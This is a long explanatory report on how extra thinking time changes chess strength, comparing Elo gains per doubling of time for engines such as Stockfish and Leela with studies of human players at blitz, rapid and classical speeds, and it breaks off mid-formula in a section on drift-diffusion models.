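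The time version 14 needs to catch up with version 17 grows in slower games, even though the Elo gap between them is smaller than in fast games. In the ratings published by Computer Chess Index (2026), version 17 stood 113 points above version 14 at the short time control, 61 at the long one and 75 at the very long one. Draws bring the ratings closer together in slow games, as they do in Komodo's self-play matches, so the smaller gap does not mean that the better engine matters less.

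A widening factor is what the error model predicts from better judgment. It does not prove that judgment improved, though, because a more selective search could have the same effect. From the starting position, Stockfish 10 visits about 7 times as many positions as Stockfish 17 to reach depth 20, 21 times as many to reach depth 30 and 338 times as many to reach depth 49. Skipping slightly more at every ply compounds. (The two versions don't search a given depth equally thoroughly, so these ratios are not time odds.)

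Some of the progress comes purely from speed. Stockfish saves work by updating its network's calculations after each move instead of redoing them. When the developers switched this shortcut off in August 2023, in a version between 16 and 17, the engine slowed from 1.29 million to 0.70 million positions per second and lost 68 Elo, give or take 10, in 60-second games from lopsided openings. The engine evaluated positions the same way with and without the shortcut, so the test in effect measured the value of thinking time, which was 76 Elo per doubling.

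Extra knowledge can also add very little strength. The developers tested successive versions with a database of exact results for every ending with six or fewer pieces. In 10-second games, the database added about 16 Elo to version 11 but only 3 to version 15, apparently because the later engine had learned to play most of these endings well enough without it.

Part of the gain between Stockfish 17 and 18 came with version 17.1 (March 2025), which added up to 20 Elo by Stockfish's own tests. A hobbyist, Kovaci, tested version 18 against Houdini 6.03, a leading engine from before neural-network evaluation, and reported the results in *The 100:1 Time Odds Massacre*, a TalkChess thread from spring 2026. Stockfish had 9 seconds a game plus 0.1 seconds per move, while Houdini had 15 minutes plus 10 seconds per move. Stockfish won 41 games, drew 49 and lost 10, which is a lead of 111 Elo, with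 a margin of error from about 65 to 160. A hundredfold time advantage, or 6.6 doublings, was not enough for Houdini to match the newer engine.

Kovaci played Houdini against 20 modern engines, giving it a hundred times as much time as its opponents, and reports that it had scored 50.6% after 400 games. The overall score is fairly reliable, but each opponent had played only 20 games by then, too few to say much about how they rank against each other. In one game Stockfish 17 was ahead by 2.5 pawns, by its own evaluation, and still lost. This may show how an engine plays when it judges positions well but has almost no time to search.

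### Neural networks with and without search

Engines such as AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero use a large neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and a search to test the suggested moves. The network can also play without the search, so testers can measure how strong it is alone and how much the search adds.

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes a chess network that plays without looking ahead. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a network of 270 million parameters to predict how Stockfish 16 would evaluate each legal move. The network then played the move with the highest predicted evaluation. Its Lichess blitz rating reached 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The researchers suggest that the ratings differ because people resign positions in which programs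 play on, because the two groups rarely meet and so their ratings may not be comparable, and because programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

The network played without search, with one exception. When all of its top five moves seemed certain to win, it tended to switch between plans and sometimes failed to win, so Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm the position and choose among the five. The network had also learned to judge positions from a huge amount of earlier searching on other positions. Stockfish would have needed about 8,864 days on a single processor to produce the 15.3 billion evaluations in the training data.

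Search still made networks of this kind much stronger. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, 400 searches per move raised AlphaZero's rating from 1992 to 2470 and Leela's from 2418 to 2858. Each search follows one path down the tree of possible moves, and the network usually evaluates a new position at the end.

Braun measured the effect over a much wider range in September 2026. He trained a network of 6.32 million parameters from scratch in two and a half days, on a machine rented for $43.20, and tested it against Stockfish 13 limited to fixed numbers of positions.

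| Searches per move | Elo | Gain over the row above | Gain per doubling |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,658 | – | – |
| 100 | 2,456 | 798 | – |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 | 41 |

Each rating comes from a 100-game match, so the last gain of 137 could be from about 70 to 200. The gain also depends on the opponent. Braun played two versions of each match and used the closer one; in the other set, the last gain was 179. The fall from 469 is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 189 and 137 may well be. The two largest budgets also ran several searches at once, which slightly weakens play, so the gain from searching alone may be slightly higher than the table shows.

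Braun then trained a network with 13.4 times fewer parameters on stored positions from self-play. This smaller model reached 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move, while the larger one reached 2,925 with 1,000. Because of its poorer judgment, the smaller model needed roughly 100 times as many searches to play almost as well.

A smaller network completes each search faster, but the speedup is smaller than the reduction in size. In an earlier test, Braun used a student network 13.2 times smaller than its teacher. The student completed 186 searches in the time the teacher took for 64, but was still 166 Elo weaker. It needed 850 searches to match the teacher.

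It is unclear whether a weaker network catches up or falls further behind when both search more. One of Braun's student networks trailed its teacher by 176 Elo when each had 25 searches and by 258 when each had 250, a widening that the error model would predict. With the final pair of networks, the gap was 417 at 10,000 searches and 378 at 100,000, but the matches were too short to show whether it really changed. Extra searching didn't bring the weaker network close to the stronger one in either case.

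Alsakka compared search with training on one small network of 3.45 million parameters. The network rated 2448 without search, on a scale he did not calibrate against any public list. It reached 2734 with 800 searches per move and 2967 after four further doublings. That is about 58 Elo per doubling, with no visible decline, though the error margins of 76 to 115 points on each rating are too wide to rule out a moderate decline. Training on eight times as much data added about 90 Elo, as much as tripling the searches would, and making the network up to twice as large added no detectable gain. He notes that data and size might matter more for a network trained on a larger scale.

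Braun set the budget in searches rather than seconds so that the result wouldn't depend on the hardware. A faster machine finishes the same searches earlier and plays the same. But someone waiting for a move cares about seconds, and time doesn't always grow in proportion to the number of searches. Alsakka's network took 1.3 seconds for 800 searches and 14 seconds for 12,800, so sixteen times the searches took about eleven times as long.

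Which method looks better can depend on whether thinking is measured in searches or seconds. Alsakka tried a variant that first considers many moves briefly and then concentrates on a few. On his rating scale, it seemed to equal the ordinary search in about a fifth of the time. In direct matches of thousands of games, it was about 200 Elo weaker with the same number of searches, and about equal with the same number of seconds (17 Elo weaker, with a margin of nearly 50). The rating scale was too coarse to show the loss of strength, which roughly cancelled out the gain in speed.

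### Better programs and faster computers together

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 with the computing power each had used. Ten times the computing power went with 242 more Elo points, or 73 per doubling. This often-quoted result compares different programs, so it doesn't measure the gain from giving one program more time. Computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, and they attribute the remaining 12% to other causes, such as better algorithms.

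This regression compares different programs, so it does not show how much a fixed program gains from more time. Later programs ran on faster computers and were also better written. When hardware and software improve together, fitting a line to computing power alone counts the gains from software as gains from hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that software mattered a great deal: a modern program running on a personal computer from 1994 would have played at Garry Kasparov's level, years before the supercomputer Deep Blue beat him.

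The figure of 73 Elo per doubling nonetheless falls among the self-play results, most of which lie between 50 and 150 at ordinary speeds. Deep Blue's designers had planned on a similar value, 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed, or about 60 per doubling. The agreement with self-play is partly luck, because a single straight line over sixty years averages the much larger gains per doubling of early programs with the smaller gains of later ones, and also includes whatever the programmers contributed.

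### More processors on one search

When Stockfish runs on several processors, each runs a "thread" that searches the same position, and the threads store their results in a shared table in memory. A thread that reaches a position another has already examined can look up the result. The table needs more memory as the number of threads grows. Stockfish's FAQ recommends 64 megabytes for one thread in a 60-second game and 512 megabytes for eight.

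Stored results help even when the engine runs on a single thread. Shrinking the table that holds them from 64 megabytes to 1 weakened version 15.1 by about 48 Elo in 60-second games. In games four times as long, shrinking it from 256 megabytes to 1 weakened the engine by 95 Elo, because it had more earlier results to lose.

In the developers' older 60-second test, eight threads gained 179 Elo and eight times the time gained 218. Each match had 1,000 games, and the difference of 39 Elo has a margin of about 21, so extra time was clearly better. The developers describe this as 82% efficiency, since 179 is 82% of 218, but the loss is larger when measured in time. If eight times the time is three doublings at 73 Elo each, then 179 Elo is about two and a half doublings, so eight threads gained about as much as five to six times the time would have.

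At 10 seconds a game, eight threads gained 327 Elo over one. The developers then played the eight threads against a single thread with eight times as long, and the single thread won by 66 Elo, give or take 7. Adding the two results suggests that eight times as long would gain a single thread about 393 Elo, and that eight threads achieve about 83% of that gain.

A newer series of tests goes up to 64 threads. To measure the search method separately from the hardware, the developers limited the number of positions searched in a game instead of the time, and measured how many more positions several threads need in total to play as well as one. In very short games, 64 threads needed about twice as many, so about half their work was wasted and they played like a single thread running about 32 times as fast. The wasted share shrank as the limit on positions was raised. In what they call a leap of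 faith, the developers extrapolate to at least 80% efficiency for more than 300 threads at the long time controls of engine championships. Real machines lose some more efficiency because each processor tends to slow down when all of them are busy.

Braun found the same dependence on the number of searches per move when several searches run at once on one tree. Each new search then has to choose its path before the others have returned their results. With 1,000 searches per move, running 16 at a time made matches about eleven times faster and lowered playing strength by 45 Elo, a loss within the margin of error. With 100 searches per move, the loss was about 235 Elo. When there are more searches per move, the engine would eventually have visited more of the positions it picked too early, so picking them early does less harm.

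### Separate searches and voting copies

Sharing matters more than the loss at 64 threads might suggest. Ruoss and colleagues included Stockfish 16 in their tournament in two forms that used about the same total time. One searched every legal move separately for 50 milliseconds, or about 1.5 seconds for a typical position with 30 moves, and then played the best. The other ran a single 1.5-second search. The single search was rated 2935 and the divided one 2711.

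In a single search, once the engine has found a good move, it can use that move's value to reject most of the others quickly and spend the time it saves on the few that remain. The divided search spends as much time on a blunder as on the best move. Stockfish's developers measured a milder form of this loss when they had version 15.1 find its five best moves instead of one, which lowered its strength by 235 Elo in 60-second games. When they fixed the search depth at 18 plies and gave it ample time, finding five moves raised its strength by 64 Elo. Examining alternatives more closely therefore helps if the engine has extra time to do it.

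Copies share even less when they think separately and then vote. In the error model, if *n* copies each think for time *t* and their random errors are independent, averaging their estimates gives an expected error of b² + s²/(nt). One copy thinking for *n* times as long would have the same expected error, so eight copies with one minute each would equal one copy with eight minutes. The built-in misjudgment *b* remains in both cases, since all the copies have it.

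Copies of one mind are unlikely to make independent errors, however. If a share *r* of the random part is common to all of them, the expected error becomes

b² + r·s²/t + (1 − r)·s²/(nt)

With the earlier numbers (eight copies, one minute each and *r* at one half), this gives 100 + 800 + 100 = 1,000. One copy reaches that level in 1 minute and 47 seconds, so adding the other seven has the same effect as giving one copy 47 more seconds. At eight minutes, one copy would be down to 300. In the extreme case, identical engines search the same positions in the same order, so they all choose the same move and the vote adds nothing.

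Alsakka had several independently trained chess networks vote on each move and found that the most popular choice never beat the best single network. He attributes this to the networks sharing errors, which voting does not cancel. This self-published result is the only chess evidence on voting cited here, and it comes from his own small networks. Engines from different programmers may share fewer mistakes.

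When Alsakka's networks all chose the same move, it was Stockfish's first choice 94% of the time. When they all disagreed, the figure was 37%, and the average loss rose from 20 centipawns to 78. A player with limited time could use disagreement among quick move choices to decide which positions to search for longer.

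## Human chess at blitz, rapid and classical speeds

Nobody has measured human players the way testers measured Komodo, because a person can't play a match against an identical copy with more thinking time. Comparing a player's official blitz and classical ratings doesn't measure how much worse people play when they hurry.

### Why the rating lists hide the loss

Suppose everyone plays 300 points worse in blitz than in classical chess. Players with classical ratings of 2800, 2500 and 2200 then play blitz at the classical level of 2500, 2200 and 1900. Each is still 300 points better than the next and still scores 85% against them. Ratings depend only on scores, so the blitz list ends up with the same gaps as the classical list. If the two lists also have the same average, they are identical, and the blitz ratings do not reflect the 300-point drop.

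For two lists with the same players and the same average,

blitz rating − classical rating = average loss of all players − this player's loss

A player whose blitz rating is 100 points above their classical rating loses 100 points less playing strength than the average player when moving from classical to blitz. The average loss can't be worked out from this difference, and could be 100 points or 1,000.

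Comparing engine ratings across time controls can be badly misleading. In January 2026 a poster on the TalkChess forum noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on the CCRL blitz list but 3600 on the rapid list, as if it played better with less time, and concluded that at least one figure must be wrong. Kominek (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, replied that the two lists are unconnected pools and that fast games spread the engines' ratings further apart.

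Rating scales for human players also differ by speed. Chess.com ratings are much closer together in rapid than in blitz, according to *Accuracy And Ratings On Chess.com*, so a 100-point lead there doesn't mean the same thing at both speeds.

A shared rating system for blitz, rapid and classical chess does not show how much strength players lose at faster speeds. Krunic (2024), in *Interview with Ken Regan*, describes the Universal Rating System, which the rating experts Jeff Sonas and Mark Glickman created to rate all three speeds together. Predicted results depend on the difference between the players' ratings, so if both players in every game have the same clock, subtracting 300 points from both in each blitz game changes no prediction. Only games with unequal clocks, or an evaluation of the moves themselves, can show the loss.

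### How far the order of players survives

The lists can show whether the same people do best at different speeds. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, examined three samples of blitz tournaments in which each player had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time. Results in these events accounted for up to 81% of the variance in the players' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.9.

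The 19% of variance that blitz results leave unexplained still allows sizeable individual differences. The typical error in guessing a rating from blitz results is √0.19, or 44%, of the standard deviation of ratings. In a tournament where the standard deviation is 200 points, that is 87 points. The share explained also depends on how widely the entrants' ratings vary. If the standard deviation were only 100 points and the typical error were still 87, blitz results would explain about 24% of the variance.

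Measurements of move quality agree with Burns's results. The University at Buffalo course notes *CSE702 Week 2+: Elo Ratings and Raw Metrics* compare the moves of players in Titled Tuesday, a weekly blitz tournament on Chess.com, with their FIDE classical ratings. When players are grouped by rating and the smallest groups are left out, the average value lost per move falls in roughly a straight line as the classical rating rises. The groups therefore keep their order in blitz, although averaging hides individuals who are unusually good or bad at it.

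Gukesh Dommaraju was the classical world champion in 2025, but ChessBase's *Is Gukesh calculating too much?* called his blitz ranking modest. A rating formula proposed on ChessBase would give a rapid game 29% of the weight of a classical game, and a blitz game 18%.

But a tournament could finish in the same order even if every player blundered twice as often. Measuring blunders therefore requires evaluating the moves independently of the game results.

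### Grandmaster blunders in rapid and classical games

In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program to count grandmasters' blunders in classical games, rapid games and blindfold rapid games, in which the players could not see the position. The rapid and blindfold games came from six annual tournaments in Monaco between 1993 and 1998. Each player had about 30 minutes in these games, while classical games of the time often took three hours or more per player.

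One study found significantly more mistakes in rapid than in classical games, and concluded that having less time had reduced the quality of play. Players made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves in rapid games and 7.63 in blindfold games, but this difference was not significant.

Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the Monaco games with Rybka 3, a much newer program, set to search 10 plies. They counted a move as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than Rybka's top move, unless the player still had an advantage of at least 3 pawns afterwards. They then did the same for the Monaco tournaments of 2002 to 2007.

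| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1993–1998, as counted by Chabris and Hearst | 6.85 | 7.63 |
| 1993–1998, as counted by Jeremic and colleagues | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, as counted by Jeremic and colleagues | 5.84 | 8.42 |

The first two rows describe the same games, but Rybka found 5% more blunders than the other program in the rapid games and 18% more in the blindfold games. Blunder rates can therefore be compared only when they come from the same program and settings.

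Jeremic and colleagues strongly supported the finding that grandmasters err more in rapid than in classical games, but did not repeat the comparison. In Monaco, each pair of players met once at rapid speed and once blindfold, which gave 396 natural pairs of games for each period. Classical games have no such natural match, and leading grandmasters have played each other so often that choosing one game to compare would be arbitrary. Any comparison of classical and rapid games has this problem, because the games may differ in their openings and in how hard the players were trying to win.

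The fall in the rapid rate from 7.21 to 5.84 also shows that human players change over time. The time control in Monaco had hardly changed. Jeremic, a grandmaster, thinks the main reason was that FIDE shortened most classical games to about four hours from 2000 onwards, so players learned to decide faster. The field had also become stronger, with its average rating rising from 2634 in 1993 to 2730 in 2007. Practice at a given speed may reduce how much that speed worsens a player's decisions.

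### Regan's estimates from move quality

Regan's intrinsic performance ratings account for both blunders and the many small inaccuracies that also lose points but are left out of a blunder count. He fits his model to in-person classical games from 2010 to 2019, so the rating he computes from faster games is the classical rating of a player who would make moves of that quality in classical games.

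His newest published figures come from a talk in August 2025. Regan (2025), in *A Statistical Spectroscope for Fair Play and Growing Minds*, gives these reductions for the most common rapid and blitz clocks:

| Speed | Clock for each player | Minutes for 60 moves | Move quality compared with classical |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Classical | 90 minutes for 40 moves, then 30 more, plus 30 seconds a move | 150 | – |
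| Rapid | 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move | 25 | 240 lower |
| Blitz | 3 minutes plus 2 seconds a move | 5 | 575 lower |

Both reductions have a margin of error of about 25 points. Regan gave the same two figures in his 2024 and 2025 talks, and the rapid measurement dates from 2015.

A master with a classical rating of 2200 would thus play blitz about as well as a 1625 player, roughly a good club player, plays classical chess. A world champion rated 2800 would play blitz about as well as a master plays classical chess. If move quality carried over directly into results, a player with a classical clock would score about 80 points in 100 games against the same player with a rapid clock, and 96 or 97 with the opponent on a blitz clock.

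The drop looks much smaller in pawns. For the 2024 Chess Olympiad, the University at Buffalo notes fit a straight line to the average loss per move, scaled down when one side is well ahead:

average loss in pawns = 0.3549 − 0.0001114 × rating

This gives a loss of 0.110 pawns per move for a player rated 2200 and 0.174 for one rated 1625. The difference of 0.064 pawns per move adds up to about two and a half pawns over forty moves.

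These estimates would be wrong if Regan's model misjudged the kinds of position that arise in fast games. He tested it on players rated 2000 to 2200 at the 2024 world senior team championship, sorting positions by hazard, the loss he expects from a player of a given rating. In quiet positions, with at most half the normal hazard, the model rated their moves at 1635 (±125). In sharp positions, with at least twice the normal hazard, it rated them at 2345 (±125). The players spent nearly the same time on both, 145 seconds a move in quiet positions and 151 in sharp ones. The true loss is probably larger than 575 points if blitz produces more sharp positions than classical chess, and smaller if it produces more quiet ones.

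Regan also cautions that faster play shifts the balance between strategic judgment and the ability to avoid tactical mistakes, and that his ratings may give too much credit for accuracy and too little for setting the opponent difficult problems. He used to consider online and in-person blitz equal in quality, but more precise calibration now suggests that online blitz might be about 35 points better at 3 minutes plus 1 second a move, though he considers the question open.

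### Running short of time within a game

Many players run low on time before move 40 in classical games, so fast and slow play can be compared within one tournament. At the senior championship, the overall quality of moves by players rated 2000 to 2200 corresponded to a rating of 2175 ± 35. On the 633 turns when they had three minutes or less left, it fell to 1540 ± 280. When they had an average of a minute or less for each remaining move up to move 40, not counting the increment, it was 1685 ± 200.

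The drop of 635 points with under three minutes left is close to Regan's figure for blitz, although the margin of error on that drop runs from 350 to more than 900. The positions had average hazard by Regan's measure, but players may have run short of time because their games were hard in some way that hazard does not capture.

*Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) tries to separate the effect of the clock from that of the position. It describes a program trained to imitate human moves in online games, using both the position and the time on the clock. In a sample of 329,000 positions from bullet (faster than blitz), blitz and rapid games, people lost 60 centipawns a move when they had plenty of time and 136 when their time was critically short.

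To see how much of this was due to the clock, the researchers took positions in which the human had been in time trouble and changed only the time given to the program. People had blundered in 11.6% of the positions where time was critical. The program blundered in 11.4% of them with the real clock and 9.0% with a comfortable one.

By this estimate, time pressure raised the blunder rate by about a quarter, while the average loss in the raw comparison more than doubled. The two measures differ, but harder positions probably explain a good part of the raw decline. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) likewise found that in three-minute games, a small increase in a position's difficulty affected the blunder rate more than a large increase in available time. The program only predicts how people would play with a comfortable clock, and nobody has tested that prediction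 by giving players in time trouble extra minutes.

### Recognition against calculation

Psychologists have long argued about why masters play so well, and they use fast chess as evidence. One side gives most of the credit to recognition. Over thousands of hours, a master learns a great many patterns, and a familiar one immediately suggests a plausible move. The master still looks ahead, but recognition narrows the search, typically to fewer than a hundred positions. Adriaan de Groot's early studies support this view, since they found that leading players and amateurs searched to about the same depth and examined about the same number of positions. The other side, which the psychologist Dennis Holding represented in the 1980s, gives much more weight to calculating and judging possible lines.

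If strong players rely mostly on recognition, which takes seconds, they should play only slightly worse with less time. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, tested this using Garry Kasparov's simultaneous displays, in which he played about half a dozen grandmasters at once. He performed only slightly below his normal rating, although he had far less time per move than in a tournament.

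*Time Pressure, Skill, and Move Quality in Chess* (Calderwood, Klein and Crandall, 1988) compared stronger and weaker players at normal and blitz speed and found that the weaker players' moves deteriorated more at blitz. Burns's 81% figure is the third main piece of evidence for recognition. He also predicted that restricting search would narrow the gaps between players, but less among the strongest, and his tournament results matched this prediction.

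On the other side, Chabris and Hearst found extra blunders in rapid games, and van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007) tested the role of recognition in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*. They reasoned that if strong players relied on recognition more than weak ones did, faster games should hurt the weak players more and leave the strong ones at least as far ahead. They found that the difference in skill predicted the result less well as time limits got shorter, both in games between players of various strengths on an internet chess server and in world championship matches. They concluded that slow processes such as calculation are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

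Van Harreveld and colleagues also questioned whether Kasparov's loss of about 100 rating points was slight. It would have moved him from first in the world to around tenth at the time, and to around sixtieth in the rankings when they wrote.

Calderwood and her colleagues found that weaker players suffered more from speed, while van Harreveld and colleagues found that they did relatively better in fast games. Both can be true if fast play is also more erratic. As an invented example, suppose a strong player loses 3 pawns' worth of value over a slow game and a weak one loses 5, and chance shifts the difference along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 pawns. The strong player comes out ahead about 75% of the time. In a fast game, the losses might rise to 5 and 8, and the standard deviation to 6. The weak player's moves have deteriorated more, yet the strong player comes out ahead only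 about 69% of the time. Narrower results in fast games therefore don't by themselves show that strong players depend on calculation, because blunders and time forfeits can also produce them.

The 81% doesn't settle the dispute in favour of recognition either. Five minutes leaves time for some calculation, and players who calculate well slowly may also calculate well fast. Gobet replied to Chabris and Hearst for the recognition side in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*. In his view, their data support a theory in which recognition guides a selective search, and such a theory also allows for play to get somewhat worse when time is short.

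The two sides are partly explaining different things. Burns asked why some people play better than others, and knowledge acquired over years could account for nearly all of that difference. How much the same person improves with more time is a separate question. If everyone gained exactly 575 points from a classical clock, blitz results could explain all the differences between players without showing how much the extra time helped.

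### The gain per doubling

Regan's figures suggest that human players gain an average of about 117 points per doubling of thinking time between blitz and classical speeds. A classical clock gives 150 minutes for sixty moves and the blitz clock gives 5, a ratio of 30, or about 4.9 doublings. Dividing the 575-point loss at blitz by 4.9 gives the estimate. His rapid figure allows separate estimates for blitz to rapid and rapid to classical.

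| Minutes for 60 moves | Doublings | Difference in quality | Gain per doubling | Range from margin of error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 to 150 | 4.9 | 575 | 117 | 112–122 |
| 5 to 25 | 2.3 | 335 | 144 | 129–159 |
| 25 to 150 | 2.6 | 240 | 93 | 83–103 |

The ranges cover only the margins of error that Regan states, and treat the rapid and blitz errors as independent. The classical time limit adds more uncertainty, because his model was trained on classical games with varying limits. The overall gain would be 125 points per doubling if the limit were 120 minutes, FIDE's minimum for strong players, and 107 if it were 210 minutes, as in some elite events. With the margin of error included, a fair range for the whole span from blitz to classical chess is 100 to 130 points per doubling, though this doesn't account for the doubts about the model.

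Humans, like engines, gain less from each doubling of thinking time as time controls get slower. A doubling between rapid and classical adds about two-thirds as much as one between blitz and rapid. That is still more than the 51 to 73 points Komodo gained from a doubling at its slowest time controls, though many draws between the two copies of Komodo held its figures down. Regan's estimates stop at classical, so extending the line to ten or a hundred times as much thinking time would be a guess.

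Kasparov's displays suggest a lower figure. If he divided a normal amount of time evenly among six boards, each game got a sixth of it, the same reduction as from Regan's classical clock to his rapid one. A sixfold reduction is 2.6 halvings, so Kasparov's loss of 100 points comes to 39 points per doubling of time, less than half of Regan's 93. He may have lost less from haste than most players, as the stronger players did in the study by Calderwood and her colleagues, or his opponents may have played below their usual level against the world champion. The two figures need not agree, because Kasparov's comes from one player's results and Regan's from the quality of many players' moves.

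### Players who halve their own time

Some online games provide a more direct test, because the two players start with different amounts of time. In Lichess tournaments, a player can give up half their time before the game starts, which the site calls berserking. *Fair time handicaps*, an article on Lichess, analyses tens of thousands of tournament games in which only the stronger player berserked and both players were rated between 1500 and 2300. It measures how far the stronger player's results fell short of what the ratings predicted.

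| Normal time for the game | Time after halving | Cost in rating points |
|---|---|---:|
| 5 minutes | 2½ minutes | 155 |
| 3 minutes | 1½ minutes | 168 |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 293 |

Halving the time for a five-minute game lowers a player's strength by 155 points, which is also the gain from doubling the shorter time back to five minutes. This is slightly more than Regan's average gain of 144 points per doubling between 5 and 25 minutes, as expected if the gain shrinks steadily as time increases. The agreement is encouraging because one method uses game results and the other uses the quality of moves.

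Thirty seconds for sixty moves is half a second per move, so hand speed and losing on time must account for much of the figure of 293, and judgment probably for little of it. For games on a real board, the author adds 30 seconds to both clocks to allow for moving the pieces.

The figures for longer games may also be too high. The player with less time was the favourite in all of these games, and Berg found that human underdogs score somewhat better than the Elo formula predicts, so part of the shortfall could have appeared even with equal clocks. Players also choose when to halve their time, and someone who does it against an opponent they expect to beat easily may lose less by it than the average player would.

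The author then used the fitted curve to set time handicaps for a tournament among five friends, with the weaker player always getting 4 minutes plus 2 seconds a move. The favourites scored 10½ out of 20, close to the intended 50%, but with so few games the handicaps could have been off by more than 100 rating points.

### Humans against programs at different speeds

When a person plays a program and both get more time, the person's results improve only if the person gains more from it than the program does. In the 1990s, people often seemed to gain more. Viswanathan Anand, then second in the world, played eight games against Schröder's program Rebel in 1998. Rebel won the four blitz games 3–1 and the two games with 15 minutes a side 1½–½, but Anand won the two at tournament speed 1½–½. Kasparov lost a short match at 25 minutes a side to the program ChessGenius in 1994, then beat the much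 more powerful Deep Blue 4–2 in classical games in 1996.

The direction of these results fits a human gain of 100 points or more per doubling of thinking time, since Deep Blue's designers expected only about 60 from their machine. But Anand's match is far too short to estimate the size of the gain, and Kasparov faced two different machines. The results could also reflect the different strengths of humans and programs. Programs of that time rarely missed a short tactical trick but were poor at long-term planning, while people in a hurry miss tactics first. A slower clock let the human check for tricks, which removed much of the program's advantage, so the same players might have gained less from extra time against other humans.

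## Time spent on single moves and chess problems

Chess servers and tournament clocks record how long players think about each move, and in the raw records longer thinking is associated with worse moves. A grandmaster who takes five minutes over a move is less likely to find the best one than a grandmaster who takes one minute, and amateurs show the same pattern. However, among moves that took equally long, players with more time left on the clock choose slightly better moves, and amateurs make better moves in games with longer time limits. Both patterns can hold because players decide how long to think, and they think longest when they can't see what to play.

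### Grandmasters' long thoughts

*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) has the clearest figures for professionals. The researchers took 80,359 moves from 1,592 tournament games played from 2014 to 2017, in which both players were rated at least 2500 and had at least two hours each. They left out each player's first fifteen moves, which professionals often know by heart, and used Stockfish 14 to find the best move in every remaining position. The players chose that move 56.5% of the time and took 2.7 minutes per move on average.

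Strong players may be both faster and better, so Sunde and colleagues compared each player's moves only with that player's other moves in the same game. They also controlled for the move number and whether the player stood better or worse, and found that each extra minute spent on a move was associated with a 2.3 percentage point lower chance of finding the best move.

They then added the time left on the clock and two measures of difficulty: the number of positions Stockfish had to visit to reach a fixed depth, which averaged 6.5 million, and the gap in value between the best move and the second-best. The table converts their estimates into round differences between two moves. The thinking times come from a separate calculation.

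| Difference between two moves | Thinking time | Chance of the best move (percentage points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 more minute spent on the move | – | −1.6 |
| 10 more minutes left on the clock | +57 seconds | +0.6 |
| 10 million more positions for Stockfish to visit | +12 seconds | −5.6 |
| Best move ahead of the second-best by a pawn, not level with it | −34 seconds | +13.4 |

Controlling for difficulty weakened the link between longer thinking and worse moves but didn't remove it. The link is also small when measured by how much value a move loses instead of whether it was the best move. An extra minute of thought was associated with an additional loss of only about 0.01 pawns.

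The benefit of having more time left appears only when the moves being compared took equally long. Without that condition, ten more minutes on the clock go with a chance about 2 points lower. Players with more time left think longer about the current move, and longer thinking goes with worse moves. Sunde and colleagues suggest that players with plenty of time may decide better because they feel less stress. Part of the 0.6 points may also come from easier positions, since someone with an hour left who decides in two minutes has probably found the position easy, while someone with five minutes left who spends two of them on one move has probably found it very hard.

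*Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (Zegners, Sunde and Strittmatter, 2020), a companion study by the same team, covers more than 100,000 moves from around 2,000 games. It compares each human move with the choice of an engine weakened to roughly human strength, and uses a much stronger engine to evaluate both. Players departed from the weakened engine's choice more often both when they decided quickly and when they had little time left, but they performed better in the first case and worse in the second. Zegners and colleagues interpret the better performance on fast moves as a sign of experience and intuition. The games come from the same website and years as those in the later study, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

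### A player who stops when one move looks better

The error model of a fixed mind assumed that someone else sets the thinking time. Tournament players choose how long to think about each move, and a simple model of when they stop can produce the whole pattern.

Suppose a player has to choose between two moves. Each minute the player works out one line, which favours one of the moves. The line favours the better move 90% of the time in a clear position, but only 60% of the time in a close one. The player stops and plays a move as soon as it has been favoured by two more lines than the other.

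In clear positions, the first two lines agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so the player usually decides after two minutes. In close positions they agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If they disagree, the moves are level again and the player is back at the start. When the player does stop, the chosen move is the better one in 0.81/0.82, or 99%, of clear positions and in 0.36/0.52, or 69%, of close ones. With 5,000 positions of each kind, the records would look like this:

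| Minutes spent | Decisions | Share from close positions | Better move chosen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 6,700 | 39% | 87% |
| 4 | 1,986 | 63% | 80% |
| 6 | 732 | 82% | 75% |
| 8 or more | 582 | 95% | 71% |

Long decisions look worse than quick ones because nearly all of them come from close positions. If the player had to move after two minutes, the two moves would still be level in 3,300 positions, and the player would have to guess and would be right half the time. With no limit, the player gets 77% of those positions right, which is below the 87% for quick decisions but 27 percentage points better than guessing. Over all 10,000 positions, the extra thinking raises the share of correct choices from 75% to 84%.

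A researcher who plotted this player's success against thinking time would find a downward slope and might conclude that thinking does harm. Knowing exactly how difficult each position was wouldn't fix the estimate. In the close positions, the player is right 69% of the time after either two or eight minutes, so the slope would be zero even though extra time helps. The value of extra time is how much better the player's move is than the one the same player would have chosen if stopped earlier, and game records contain only the move played.

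Sunde and colleagues explain their results with a continuous version of this idea, which psychologists call a drift-diffusion model. The evidence for one move over the other after time *t* is

Z(t) = δt + αB(t)

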